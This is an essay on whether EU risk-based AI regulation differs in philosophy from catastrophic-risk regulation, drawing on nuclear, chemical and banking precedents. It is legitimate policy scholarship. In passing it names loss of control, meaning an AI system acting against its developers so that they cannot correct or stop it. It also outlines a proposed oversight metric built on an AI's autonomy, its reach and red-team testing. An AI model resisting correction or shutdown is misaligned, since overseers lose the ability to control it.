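# Risk-based AI regulation and the regulation of catastrophic risk: are they different philosophies?

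## What risk-based regulation means, and what AI safety concerns ask of it

Risk-based regulation imposes stricter duties and more enforcement where the assessed risk is higher. Governments have used it for decades to regulate food, banking and the environment, and it is the basis of the European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence. A second approach to regulating AI has developed alongside it. Its supporters worry about catastrophic risk, the risk of a single event that causes mass casualties or very large damage. They want legal duties to apply to the most capable AI models, or to the companies that develop them, before anyone knows how people will use the models. Lawyers and risk specialists disagree about whether this is a different philosophy of regulation or the same one applied to rarer disasters.

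Suppose a recruiter buys a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. Under the AI Act that tool is a high-risk system, which puts it in the Act's second-strictest tier, and the reason is its use: a bad ranking can cost somebody a job, and the tool may repeat old patterns of discrimination. The worked examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page show how far the use decides. Software that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy falls outside the tier. Software that only files CVs in a searchable database escapes it through an exemption. All three products could run on the same underlying model. (The duties for such ranking tools have not started yet. After a postponement in July 2026, the date in the law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* is 2 December 2027.)

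Suppose a developer sells a model as an assistant for writing, coding and research, but the model might also help someone build a biological weapon. Its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider declares, is harmless, and no customer would declare a plan to build a weapon. The reason to regulate this model is what it can do, and the European Commission's *Recital 110*, a passage from the Act's explanatory preamble, lists lower barriers to weapons development among the dangers of such models.

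### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. Risk also depends on how likely the harm is. Drain cleaner is a hazard even in a locked cupboard, and moving it to a low shelf in a house with a toddler leaves the hazard the same but greatly increases the risk. Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence ..." and the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). EU product safety law uses nearly the same definition, but refers to the probability of a hazard causing harm (EUR-Lex, 2026).

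The Act does not tell anyone to multiply probability by severity, though that is the obvious way to combine them. Multiplying would make a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths exactly as bad as one certain death. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) finds that "probability", "severity" and above all "combination" are open to readings that lead to different results, and argues that the Act implies a "severity-first approach". The difference matters for rare disasters because multiplication lets a small enough probability cancel any severity, while a severity-first reading does not.

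Sometimes there is no probability to multiply. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which can be calculated, from uncertainty, where nobody knows the outcomes or their probabilities well enough to calculate it. A motor insurer can use records to find the chance that a nineteen-year-old driver will crash, but a home buyer has no such records to show whether a quiet street will still be quiet in forty years. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for advanced AI, adds a deeper kind of uncertainty, which the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call "radical uncertainty", where people cannot even list the events that might matter.

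Two principles guide the regulator's response. Proportionality means that duties should be no heavier than the danger warrants, so a town that requires lifeguards at a public pool does not require them at a paddling pool. The precautionary principle is that serious possible harm can justify action before the evidence is conclusive. Someone who leaves an unfamiliar mushroom out of a stew is applying it. Its standard statement, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, is that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Reconciling Cost-Benefit Analysis with the Precautionary Principle*). In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that every option carries risks, including inaction, so taking precautions against all of them would rule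 out every option.

Risk-based regulation in the EU has drawn on precaution as well as proportionality, so precaution is not unique to people worried about catastrophe. Gasiola and colleagues trace the concept of risk in EU law back to rules on environmental, health and safety hazards, where precaution justified acting under scientific uncertainty. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* finds both principles in the Act's advance controls.

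A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, such as drafting a wedding speech or repairing a spreadsheet, and companies can build it into many different products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as the strongest current model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Which models qualify changes as better ones arrive.

### Four aims under one name

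Almost every regulator now claims to be risk-based, so the term deserves some suspicion. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, compares European meat inspection with Australian bank supervision and finds no agreed set of practices behind the label. The regimes do share a handful of tasks, which Fry takes from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin. A regulator has to decide what the risk is a risk to, set a tolerable level, assess the risks, sort them into categories, and tie its institutions and resources to the categories. Gasiola and colleagues distinguish two roles for risk that the label obscures. Risk can be the reason for having a law, which they call "risk regulation", or it can determine how strict the law is, which is the "risk-based approach" proper. The AI Act uses risk in both ways.

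Neither sense fixes what the law is trying to achieve. Cary Coglianese (2020), in *The Law and Economics of Risk Regulation*, surveys the possible goals, and Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out four of them:

- Eliminate all risk. The Delaney Clause, in force in the United States from 1958 to 1996, barred approval of any food additive that posed any risk of cancer.
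- Reduce risk to an acceptable level. In EU product safety law a safe product may carry minimal risks, if they are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection.
- Reduce risk as far as is feasible. Parts of the US Clean Air Act take this line, which, as the legal scholar Waisman describes it, means cutting risk until a further cut would threaten the industry's existence or competitive stability.
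- Balance the reduction in risk against its cost. Waisman dates the dominance of this approach in American policy to the Reagan administration.

Good risk figures do not determine which of these aims a regulator should pursue. Coglianese shows this with an invented example in *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (The Regulatory Review, 2019). A regulator can take only one of four options, each dealing with a different danger, and its analysts are highly certain of every number.

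| Option | Probability of harm | Size of harm | Risk (probability × size) | Cost of acting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | $100 | $10 | $55 | −$45 |
| B | 0.3 | $80 | $24 | $40 | −$16 |
| C | 0.5 | $60 | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| D | 0.7 | $40 | $28 | $10 | $18 |

A regulator who targets the biggest hazard would regulate A, one who targets the biggest risk would regulate C, and one who wants the largest net benefit would regulate D. A regulator who rejects any cost above $35 would be left with C and D, and one who finds any risk above $20 unacceptable would regulate B, C and D. All of these regulators are risk-based, because they all used the same risk analysis.

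Option A is like a catastrophe in that its harm is large but improbable, and its last place is fragile. If the harm rises from $100 to $1,000 and the probability stays the same, the risk becomes $100, the net benefit becomes $45, and A ranks first by hazard, risk and net benefit. If the probability also falls to 0.01, its net benefit returns to −$45. The ranking of a rare disaster therefore depends on its size and probability, the two numbers that are hardest to get. Coglianese assumed both numbers were known in order to make a point about principles. When they are uncertain, the choice of principle matters even more.

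The AI Act does not have a single aim. Ebers reads it as a balancing law because a recital calls for proportionate rules, but he criticizes it for never weighing the benefits of AI systems. Gasiola and colleagues do find balancing in the Act, for instance in its ban on systems that infer emotions in the workplace, which has an exception for medical or safety reasons. They also cite Article 9(5), which requires the remaining risk in a high-risk system to be acceptable, as the second aim would.

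### What the safety concerns are

"AI safety" can mean anything from a chatbot's bad medical advice to human extinction. The concerns at issue in this dispute are narrower. People may misuse a model to do mass harm, with a weapon or a cyberattack. Developers may lose control of a system, so that it acts against their intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. And a failure may spread widely, because thousands of products share one model or because one accident sets off others; Recital 110 mentions a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. (The recital's list is broader than this and also covers bias, disinformation and privacy.)

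It is still hard to estimate how likely any of these harms are. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of the scientific evidence backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, covers misuse and possible loss of control, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says the report found "substantial uncertainty" about how much AI adds to the real-world risk of biological and chemical weapons, because building them involves practical obstacles that a model does not remove. Knight would call this uncertainty rather than risk, since the hazard is fairly well described but its probability is unknown.

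Worrying about these dangers doesn't commit anyone to a particular law, either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against regulating models at all and for focusing on the companies instead. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) recommends that governments first build transparency and their own expertise, because heavy rules based on today's technology may not suit future technology. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that insurers are promising overseers of catastrophic AI risk, but only with careful design and probably a government backstop. By contrast, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a game-theoretic model to warn that a weak safety rule can be worse than it looks, and that policing individual application developers might miss the firms with the most influence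 over the technology.

### Five questions to put to any AI law

The label "risk-based" may be too loose to distinguish these positions, which differ mainly on five questions: what the law regulates, what triggers its duties, when those duties begin, what evidence it requires, and what level of risk it allows.

A law can regulate a use, a model or a company. Ebers argues on principle that a true risk-based approach regulates "the risks of applications, not the technology itself". But regulating by use requires knowing the use, and a general-purpose model has too many to identify. Regulating models is also difficult, because the thresholds that determine which models are covered can go out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to extra training after the main run. Thresholds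 set before that change would have missed them. Company-level rules handle such changes better, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) lists weaknesses that include models whose weights anyone can download, licensing that favours incumbents, and a drift into box-ticking.

What a regulation targets influences, but doesn't fully determine, what triggers its duties. A CV tool is subject to duties because recruitment is on a list of sensitive uses. For models, lawmakers have mostly chosen a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which extra duties apply. Developers tend to prefer a capability threshold, a dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that a usable threshold is a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be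 measured.

The two opening cases differ most in when the risk begins. EU product law usually applies from placing on the market, when a provider first makes a product available for distribution or use in the EU. That suits a CV tool, which harms no applicant until a recruiter runs it. But a model that could help design a weapon is a hazard from the day its training ends, because someone could steal it or misuse it during internal deployment (the developer's own use of it inside the company). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in research and development before they reach the market, yet Recital 110 acknowledges that the risks can arise along a model's entire lifecycle.

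Ebers wants empirical data and a clear method before the law puts anything in a risk category. A regulator could in principle get such data for hiring tools by comparing their rankings across groups of applicants. A disaster that has never happened leaves no such record, so regulators have to rely on tests of what a model can do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call these abilities a partial proxy for risk, because a test may show that harm is possible without showing who would attempt it or what would stop them. But regulation of more familiar risks does not always rest on solid data either. According to Ebers, the EU drew up its list of high-risk uses with little empirical evidence and a lot of political bargaining.

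That leaves the question of how much risk is acceptable. Older industries often have a risk acceptance criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough to proceed. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI has no comparable criterion, either for hiring tools or for frontier models. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework has specified "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. Some critics reject the question. Ebers, drawing on the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, doubts that violations of fundamental rights can be graded from trivial to serious, and Fry argues that risk calculations tend to reproduce existing inequalities because somebody has to decide whose interests count.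 Both objections already apply to hiring tools, and a regime limited to catastrophic risk would not address them.

### Three possible answers

One view is that regulating models for their catastrophic potential is a distinct philosophy. Ebers takes this view of the AI Act's rules on "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most advanced models. He concludes that these rules have "nothing in common" with risk-based regulation because they concern effects on society as a whole and not the probability of a particular harm. (CCIA Europe, a technology trade association whose members have an interest in this conclusion, supported his research.) Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Under the Act, a model either poses systemic risk or does not. He argues that this abandons proportionality and that "systemic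 risk" is a placeholder for uncertainty.

Regulating catastrophic risk may instead be a special case of risk-based regulation, in which the same method is applied to harms of extreme severity and tiny or unknown probability. Ziosi and colleagues work much this way, taking frontier AI through the ordinary stages of risk management, from planning and identification to mitigation, and citing other researchers who adapt techniques from nuclear power and aviation. Standard practice also has tools for deep uncertainty, such as testing a decision against many possible futures when nobody can assign probabilities to them. The method doesn't fit frontier AI perfectly, and Ziosi and colleagues class several of their open problems as challenges to traditional risk management itself.

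The remaining possibility is a law that mixes the two approaches. It might scale its duties to the estimated danger, as risk-based regulation does, but use hazard as its trigger and act as a precaution before anyone has estimated a probability. Some of its answers to the five questions would then match one approach and some the other. If the approaches are distinct, their answers should differ consistently across the questions, for reasons that the choice among Coglianese's four aims cannot explain. If one is a special case of the other, applying the ordinary method to a very large harm with a very uncertain probability should be enough to produce duties on models, including their early timing.

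## Before AI: how regulators treated rare disasters

Regulators dealt with disasters that had little or no track record long before frontier AI models existed. Nuclear reactors, chlorine tanks and large banks look safe on nearly every day they operate, and counting past accidents reveals little about the next one. If the ordinary methods of risk-based regulation extend to catastrophes, there should be evidence of it in how these industries are regulated.

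### Britain's tolerability bands

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of work-related risks, developed its approach for nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a new reactor at Sizewell, recommended that HSE explain publicly what level of risk was tolerable. HSE published its first explanation in February 1988, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach to hazards in general.

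The scheme has three bands. A risk in the top band is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the activity must change or stop unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Risks in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable", and inspectors usually ask operators to do little more to reduce them. People tolerate a risk in the middle band for the sake of jobs, electricity or cheaper goods, provided the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

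That condition can be expensive, because an operator has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of chemical sites and since withdrawn, valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that an operator near the top of the middle band might have to spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. On those figures, such an operator could have to spend about £16.5 million on a measure that would save one life on average.

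The top band starts at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The bottom band lies below 1 in a million for both groups. HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in mining and quarrying, the death rate in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 14,600. Public concern often matters more than the figures. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although the historic death rate was low.

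Limits on individual risk can't deal with catastrophe by themselves. Suppose a plant exposes each of its 100,000 neighbours to a 1 in a million chance of death per year. That could mean, on average, one death every ten years or one accident every million years that kills all of them. Each neighbour's risk is the same in both cases.

HSE therefore added a criterion for large accidents. It regards the risk from a single major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure came from politics as much as from analysis. Officials had studied the refineries and chemical stores on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE based its general criterion on that judgment. It warns that the criterion may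 not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, which is also a reason not to apply the same number to AI.

HSE's approach to uncertainty is the more useful precedent. HSE accepts that regulators may sometimes have to give more weight to an accident's consequences than to its likelihood. It also holds that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk, however small the chance. HSE, a mainstream risk regulator, had adopted this position by 2001, and it is close to Gasiola and colleagues' "severity-first" reading of the AI Act.

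### Ten deaths or a thousand

How much worse is one accident that kills 1,000 people than a hundred accidents that kill 10 each? If hazard A has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10 people, and hazard B has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of killing 1,000, each causes an average of 0.0001 deaths per year, or one death every 10,000 years.

Engineers often set limits for such accidents as a line on a graph of frequency against deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives the general formula:

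P(N ≥ n) ≤ C / n^α

Here P(N ≥ n) is the yearly probability of an accident that kills at least n people. C sets how strict the limit is overall, and α sets how quickly the permitted probability falls as the death toll rises. An accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare if α = 1, and a hundred times as rare if α = 2.

HSE's criterion is a single point, 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000. Its guidance for chemical sites extended that point into a line with α = 1, so C is 50 × 1/5,000, or 0.01. *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), a Dutch decree on the safety of people near hazardous sites, gives figures of at most 1 in 100,000 per year for 10 or more deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 or more, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 or more. These figures lie on a line with α = 2 and C = 0.001.

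| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 | 1,000 |
| Probability per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Average deaths per year | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| British line (α = 1) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazard as a share of the British line | 1% | 1% |
| Dutch line (α = 2) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Hazard as a share of the Dutch line | 100% | 10,000% |

The two hazards rank equally under the British line, and both fall well below the limit. Under the Dutch line, A is exactly at the limit and B exceeds it by a factor of 100.

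According to TU Delft, the usual reason for the steeper line is public aversion to large death tolls, since a thousand deaths in one explosion may weigh more with people than a thousand separate deaths on the roads. Britain's HSE told its inspectors that recent research had questioned giving explicit extra weight to large death tolls, and that they should judge by the average number of deaths instead. The Dutch government did not apply the extra weight consistently. *How safe is safe enough?*, a Dutch thesis on industrial and flood risk, points out that the cost-benefit analyses for the country's flood defences counted each death equally.

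The Dutch line was not a strict limit either. Under the decree, authorities had to observe a limit of 1 in a million per year on the risk to any one person in a house, school or hospital. For large accidents, they only had to compare the site with the line and give their reasons, after consulting the neighbouring municipalities and letting the regional fire service comment, so Hazard B could in principle have gone ahead. *External safety under the Environment and Planning Act*, by the law firm Stibbe, gives 1 January 2024 as the date a new act would replace the decree. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* explains that the new act replaces the calculation with "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds.

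The choice of α also affects how much very large disasters add to the average number of deaths per year, which is the sum of P(N ≥ n) over every n from one upwards. For a site exactly on a line with α = 1, each tenfold step in accident size adds roughly 2.3 × C, so accidents killing 1,000 to 10,000 people contribute about as much as those killing 10 to 100. The total therefore depends on the size of the largest possible accident, and it has no limit if accident size has none. With α = 2, the total never exceeds about 1.6 × C, and small accidents make up most of it. The number of people living near a chemical plant limits how many an accident there can kill, but an engineered pandemic has no such local limit.

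A regulator can become a thousand times stricter about hazard B by raising α from 1 to 2 and keeping C fixed, without changing the target, trigger, timing or evidence. This is a very clear example of catastrophe as a special case of risk-based regulation. But a regulator needs a probability to apply either line.

### Duties by the tonne

The EU's rules for chemical sites avoid that requirement, at least in determining which sites they cover. They are named after Seveso, an Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. The current version, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), defines hazard and risk separately and sorts sites into two tiers by the quantity of dangerous substances present, a measure of hazard.

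The European Union lists the threshold quantities for each tier in an annex. For chlorine, the lower tier starts at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25. The thresholds are 50 and 200 tonnes for liquefied petroleum gas, and 5,000 and 10,000 tonnes for the most stable kind of ammonium nitrate fertiliser. For methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal in 1984, the upper tier starts at 150 kilograms.

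An operator can't avoid the rules by keeping each substance below its threshold. It must also divide each quantity by the threshold for that substance and add up the results, separately for health, physical and environmental hazards. If a total against the lower thresholds is 1 or more, the site is covered. For a site with 6 tonnes of chlorine (lower threshold 10 tonnes) and 25 tonnes of ammonia (lower threshold 50 tonnes), the total is 6/10 + 25/50 = 1.1. The site falls in the lower tier because its total against the upper thresholds is only about 0.37.

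Plants that hold the same chemicals are in the same tier, regardless of how well they are run or their safety record. Operators in both tiers must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, notify the authorities and write a prevention policy. An upper-tier operator must also produce a safety report showing that it has identified possible accident scenarios and prepared emergency plans. For a new site, the operator must notify the authority a reasonable time before construction or operation begins, and the authority must give its conclusions on the safety report before the operator starts. Duties that apply before operation begins are therefore not unique to AI safety.

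The Commission can propose to exclude a substance from the regime if it is "impossible in practice" for the substance to cause a major accident under normal or reasonably foreseeable abnormal conditions. Showing that an accident is very unlikely would not be enough.

Once the Directive covers a site, risk also affects what the operator must do. The Directive requires the prevention policy to be proportionate to the hazards, and HSE, which applied the rules in Britain, expected operators to do a deeper analysis when the hazard was larger or the risk to neighbours was higher. Hazard therefore determines which operators must do an assessment, and the results determine much of what they must do next. EU law combined hazard and risk in this way, as the third possible answer describes, long before the AI Act.

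The regime seems to work reasonably well. It covers more than 11,000 installations, and the European Commission (2025) counted an average of fewer than 22 major accidents a year from 2019 to 2022. Four years of data can't show how well it prevents the very worst accidents, because those would be too rare. In 2026 the Commission still cited the 2019 fire at the Lubrizol plant in Rouen and the 2021 explosion in Leverkusen as reasons for constant oversight, according to a news agency report, AgenSIR's *Seveso disaster*.

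Quantity is also only a proxy for danger. *Regulatory Proposals for Non-seveso Establishments* (2025) covers sites that fall below both thresholds but could still have an accident equivalent to a major one. The compute thresholds that lawmakers later adopted for AI models have the same weakness, and the harm a given amount of compute can lead to is less well understood than the harm a tonne of chlorine can do.

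### The quarrel over hazard in chemicals law

Few people object to requiring paperwork from a chemical plant because of its hazards, but banning a product because of its hazards is far more contentious. EU pesticide law, for example, bars active substances that officials classify as known or presumed human carcinogens, unless exposure is negligible. REACH, the EU's general chemicals regulation, takes a middle course. It lists substances for authorisation because of their intrinsic properties, but a company may still get permission to use one by showing that it controls the risk adequately or, in some cases, that the benefits outweigh the risk.

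Ragnar Löfstedt, a risk scholar at King's College London, described the dispute in *Risk versus Hazard* (2011). Environmental groups and some Nordic regulators tended to favour regulating by hazard, while industry and British regulators tended to favour regulating by risk. Löfstedt found that European authorities moved between the two without much consistency, and he wanted risk assessment to have a larger role. One argument for his view is that alcohol causes cancer, and a rule based only on that property would treat a daily glass of wine the same as a daily bottle of vodka. Another is that a ban can push manufacturers towards a substitute that is worse but less well studied.

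Supporters of hazard-based rules reply that exposure is the part of a risk calculation people most often get wrong. A company can describe how it expects customers to use a solvent, but it can't track how every tin is used. An assessment can also take years, during which the product stays on sale.

Bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics and can linings, is a good example for the second camp. In 2010 Denmark and France restricted it in products for infants, while the European Food Safety Authority still considered ordinary exposure safe. In 2023 the Authority cut its estimate of a safe daily intake by a factor of 20,000. Germany's risk assessment institute disputed the new figure, so the science isn't settled, but the cut makes the early restrictions look more justified. One substance can't show that hazard-based rules work better in general, because a fair test would also have to include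 chemicals that governments restricted unnecessarily.

The same disagreement applies fairly directly to AI. A general-purpose model's abilities are the hazard, and how people use it determines the exposure. Someone who thinks developers can't predict that use will want to base duties on the model's abilities, much as a Danish regulator wanted to base them on toxicity.

### Where the inspectors go

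Risk-based regulation in Britain was at least as much about where to send inspectors as about which rules apply. Fry traces its popularity there to the 1990s, when policymakers saw a crisis of over-regulation and wanted to focus scarce resources where they mattered and leave lower-risk firms alone.

The fullest statement of this view is the Hampton Review of 2005, which the businessman Philip Hampton carried out for the Treasury. British national regulators were making more than three million inspections a year. Hampton argued that no inspection should take place without a reason, and that regulators should use risk assessment to concentrate on the businesses that most needed attention. He thought this could cut inspections by up to a third. He also wanted a small number of random inspections to check whether the risk assessments were accurate.

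*Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* (2010), by Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, describes what can go wrong when a regulator scores firms one at a time. The regulator tends to find the risks it already knows how to score. It may neglect a rare event because nothing in the record points to it. It can overlook cumulative harm, as when a thousand small polluters each score low but together kill a river. It can also miss a systemic risk, such as many firms relying on the same source of funding, because that risk doesn't appear in any one firm's file.

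The collapse of the mortgage lender Northern Rock shows the limits of assessing firms one at a time. In 2006 its supervisor, the Financial Services Authority, set a gap of three years between full risk assessments of the bank, the longest its system allowed. Northern Rock raised much of its money on wholesale markets instead of from depositors. In August 2007 those markets seized up for all the banks that used them, and by September savers were queuing outside Northern Rock's branches. The Authority's internal audit (2008) strongly criticised its supervision of the bank, so part of the failure was poor execution, which would have been a problem under any regulatory philosophy. But better scoring of one lender would not have revealed that so many banks depended on the same markets.

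Hampton's method and the tolerability bands are both called "risk-based", but Black and Baldwin's criticism is much more damaging to Hampton's method. An inspection schedule depends on differences between firms that the regulator can observe, whereas a criterion for accidents with 50 deaths means that someone has to consider such an accident even at a site where nothing has ever gone wrong.

### Banks that could bring down the others

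After the financial crisis, regulators could no longer ignore system-wide risk. In finance, systemic risk is the risk that an entire system breaks down, rather than just one of its parts. Carey takes this definition from the economists Kaufman and Scott, who add that the evidence for systemic risk is correlation among most of the parts.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) divides the rules that followed the financial crisis into two groups. "Microprudential" rules make each bank sturdier through capital buffers (owners' money that absorbs losses), stress tests and disclosure. "Macroprudential" rules address risks to the financial system as a whole. Regulators can demand larger buffers from all banks when lending grows faster than the economy, and banks must write "living wills" that explain how to wind them down. The most important banks also face stricter rules and must hold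 extra capital.

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, chooses banks for that tier by scoring their size, complexity, connections to other banks, cross-border business and how hard they would be to replace. The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and deliberately leaves out how likely the failure is. The Federal Reserve, however, bases the size of the American surcharge on expected harm, which is probability times severity. It explained in 2015 that a bank whose failure would do five times as much damage as another's should hold enough capital to make its failure about five times less likely. This is hard to reconcile with Ebers's claim that rules about society-wide effects have "nothing in common" with risk-based regulation.

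Mehta proposes copying the arrangement for frontier AI, and specifically for internal deployment, which he considers one of the least governed areas. Companies would report dangerous findings to a government clearing house, which would pass them to working groups with response plans ready. Safeguards would grow with a measure he calls "Effective Compute-at-Risk":

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1 relative to the sector's current extreme. A model with an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.1 scores 5% of its training compute. If the company then connects the model to most of its internal software and reach rises to 0.8, the score becomes 40%, which would trigger stronger controls such as network isolation or independent audits. A model in a perfect sandbox would score zero, but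 a company can connect a model to other systems very quickly, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for any model above a capability threshold.

Like the Basel score, this formula leaves out probability. ECAR estimates how far the damage could spread if the model were misaligned. Two other measures partly fill the gap by recording how consistently the model behaves under pressure and how many hours experts have spent attacking it. An hour of testing with only ordinary outside access counts a fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model's internals. Mehta describes these weights as placeholders. Nobody has yet calibrated them against real failures, whereas bank regulators could consult a long history of bank failures.

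Carey sees a deeper mismatch between financial and AI risk. Financial systemic risk arises within a network of institutions, where one collapse drags down the next, and the 2008 crisis is a thoroughly documented example. The risks of general-purpose AI models come largely from their interaction with society, and he calls them speculative and diffuse. His objection is weaker when the risk does spread through a network. Mehta gives the example of a technique that defeats one laboratory's safeguards and also works on similar systems elsewhere, before any single laboratory's review can respond. The objection is stronger for bioweapons, where one model and one user might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Living wills also translate poorly to AI, because regulators can wind up a failed bank over a weekend, but nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model.

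### Should catastrophe get extra weight?

These regimes already gave large disasters special treatment, often without much theory to justify it. Two American scholars supplied theories. Cass Sunstein, who had dismissed the general precautionary principle as paralysing, defended a narrower one for catastrophic harm in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and related articles. Its mildest form only requires regulators to take the expected harm of an unlikely catastrophe seriously, because people tend to ignore dangers they can't picture. A stronger form also counts the knock-on damage, since a disaster that destroys a city's hospitals and government does more harm than the same number of scattered deaths. A still stronger form adds a margin of safety, paid for like an insurance premium.

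All of these use probabilities, even rough ones. Where regulators can't assign any, Sunstein allows that it may be reasonable to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, provided that the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it doesn't cost too much. His argument departs from ordinary risk-based regulation only here. Because this rule applies only under uncertainty in Knight's sense, whether it covers frontier AI depends heavily on whether regulators have no usable probabilities or just poor ones.

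In a 2009 paper on the economics of catastrophic climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman examined "fat-tailed" distributions, in which the probability of an event falls only slowly as its size increases. Under a bell curve, an event at least three standard deviations above the average has a probability of about 1 in 740, and one at least six above has a probability of about 1 in a billion. Under a fat-tailed curve, doubling the size of an event might cut its probability only by a factor of eight. Weitzman showed that a fat tail can arise simply from having too little data to know how widely outcomes vary. If losses also grow without limit as a society's consumption approaches zero, the expected loss has no finite value. The result of a cost-benefit analysis then depends on where the analyst stops counting worse outcomes.

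This is a more severe version of the British line with α = 1, where the total harm also depended on the largest accident anyone was willing to include.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that Weitzman's result holds only under special assumptions. One of them implies that society would pay almost anything to remove a tiny chance of ruin, and no society behaves that way. Also, if an asteroid, a pandemic and runaway climate change all carry infinite expected losses, a government can't use the argument to decide which to spend money on. The result is a better reason to distrust precise cost-benefit figures for catastrophes than to adopt any particular precaution.

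Precaution can also cause deaths. HSE warned that rules aimed at worst cases may rest on unrealistic scenarios, leading regulators to overestimate the risk and require safety measures at disproportionate cost. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear plants, electricity prices rose and people heated their homes less. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated that the resulting extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered deaths from the accident itself.

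But the shutdown came after the disaster, and an earlier precaution would have been much cheaper. In 2008 the plant's owner calculated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, well above what the plant could withstand, but it put off acting because it doubted that such a wave was likely.

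## 2018 to 2022: the EU sorts AI by its use

In July 2018, the German government set up a Data Ethics Commission and gave it one year to propose rules for data, algorithms and AI. Its members worried mainly about everyday uses of software that affect millions of people, such as profiling, scoring and surveillance, whereas nuclear and chemical regulators had worried about rare explosions and leaks.

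### From a pyramid to a list

The Data Ethics Commission (2019) recommended that rules become stricter as the potential for harm grows, and illustrated this with a five-level pyramid.

| Level | Potential for harm | Examples of what the law might require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Nothing special |
| 2 | Some | A published risk assessment, checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Approval before launch |
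| 4 | Serious | A live connection through which officials can monitor the system |
| 5 | Untenable | A complete or partial ban |

To assign an application to a tier, an assessor would consider how likely it was to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Severity depended on the rights at stake, the number of people affected and the harm to society as a whole, which the commission thought could go well beyond the sum of the harms to individuals. Likelihood depended partly on the software's role in the decision and on whether anyone could reverse the effects. The tiered approach thus included society-wide harm from the start, although Ebers later treated such harm as a reason not to count the EU's rules for the most advanced models as risk-based regulation.

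The German commission wanted the EU to turn its five-level scheme into law. Fortune (2019) called the recommendations "tough" and expected them to spread, since German privacy rules had already shaped the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. In February 2020, the European Commission published a White Paper on AI that mentioned the five levels but proposed a simpler test, which only separated high-risk applications from the rest. An application would be high-risk if it was in a sector where significant risks were typical, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was also likely to create such risks. A hospital's appointment software would meet the first condition but usually fail the second. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, would be high-risk in any sector.

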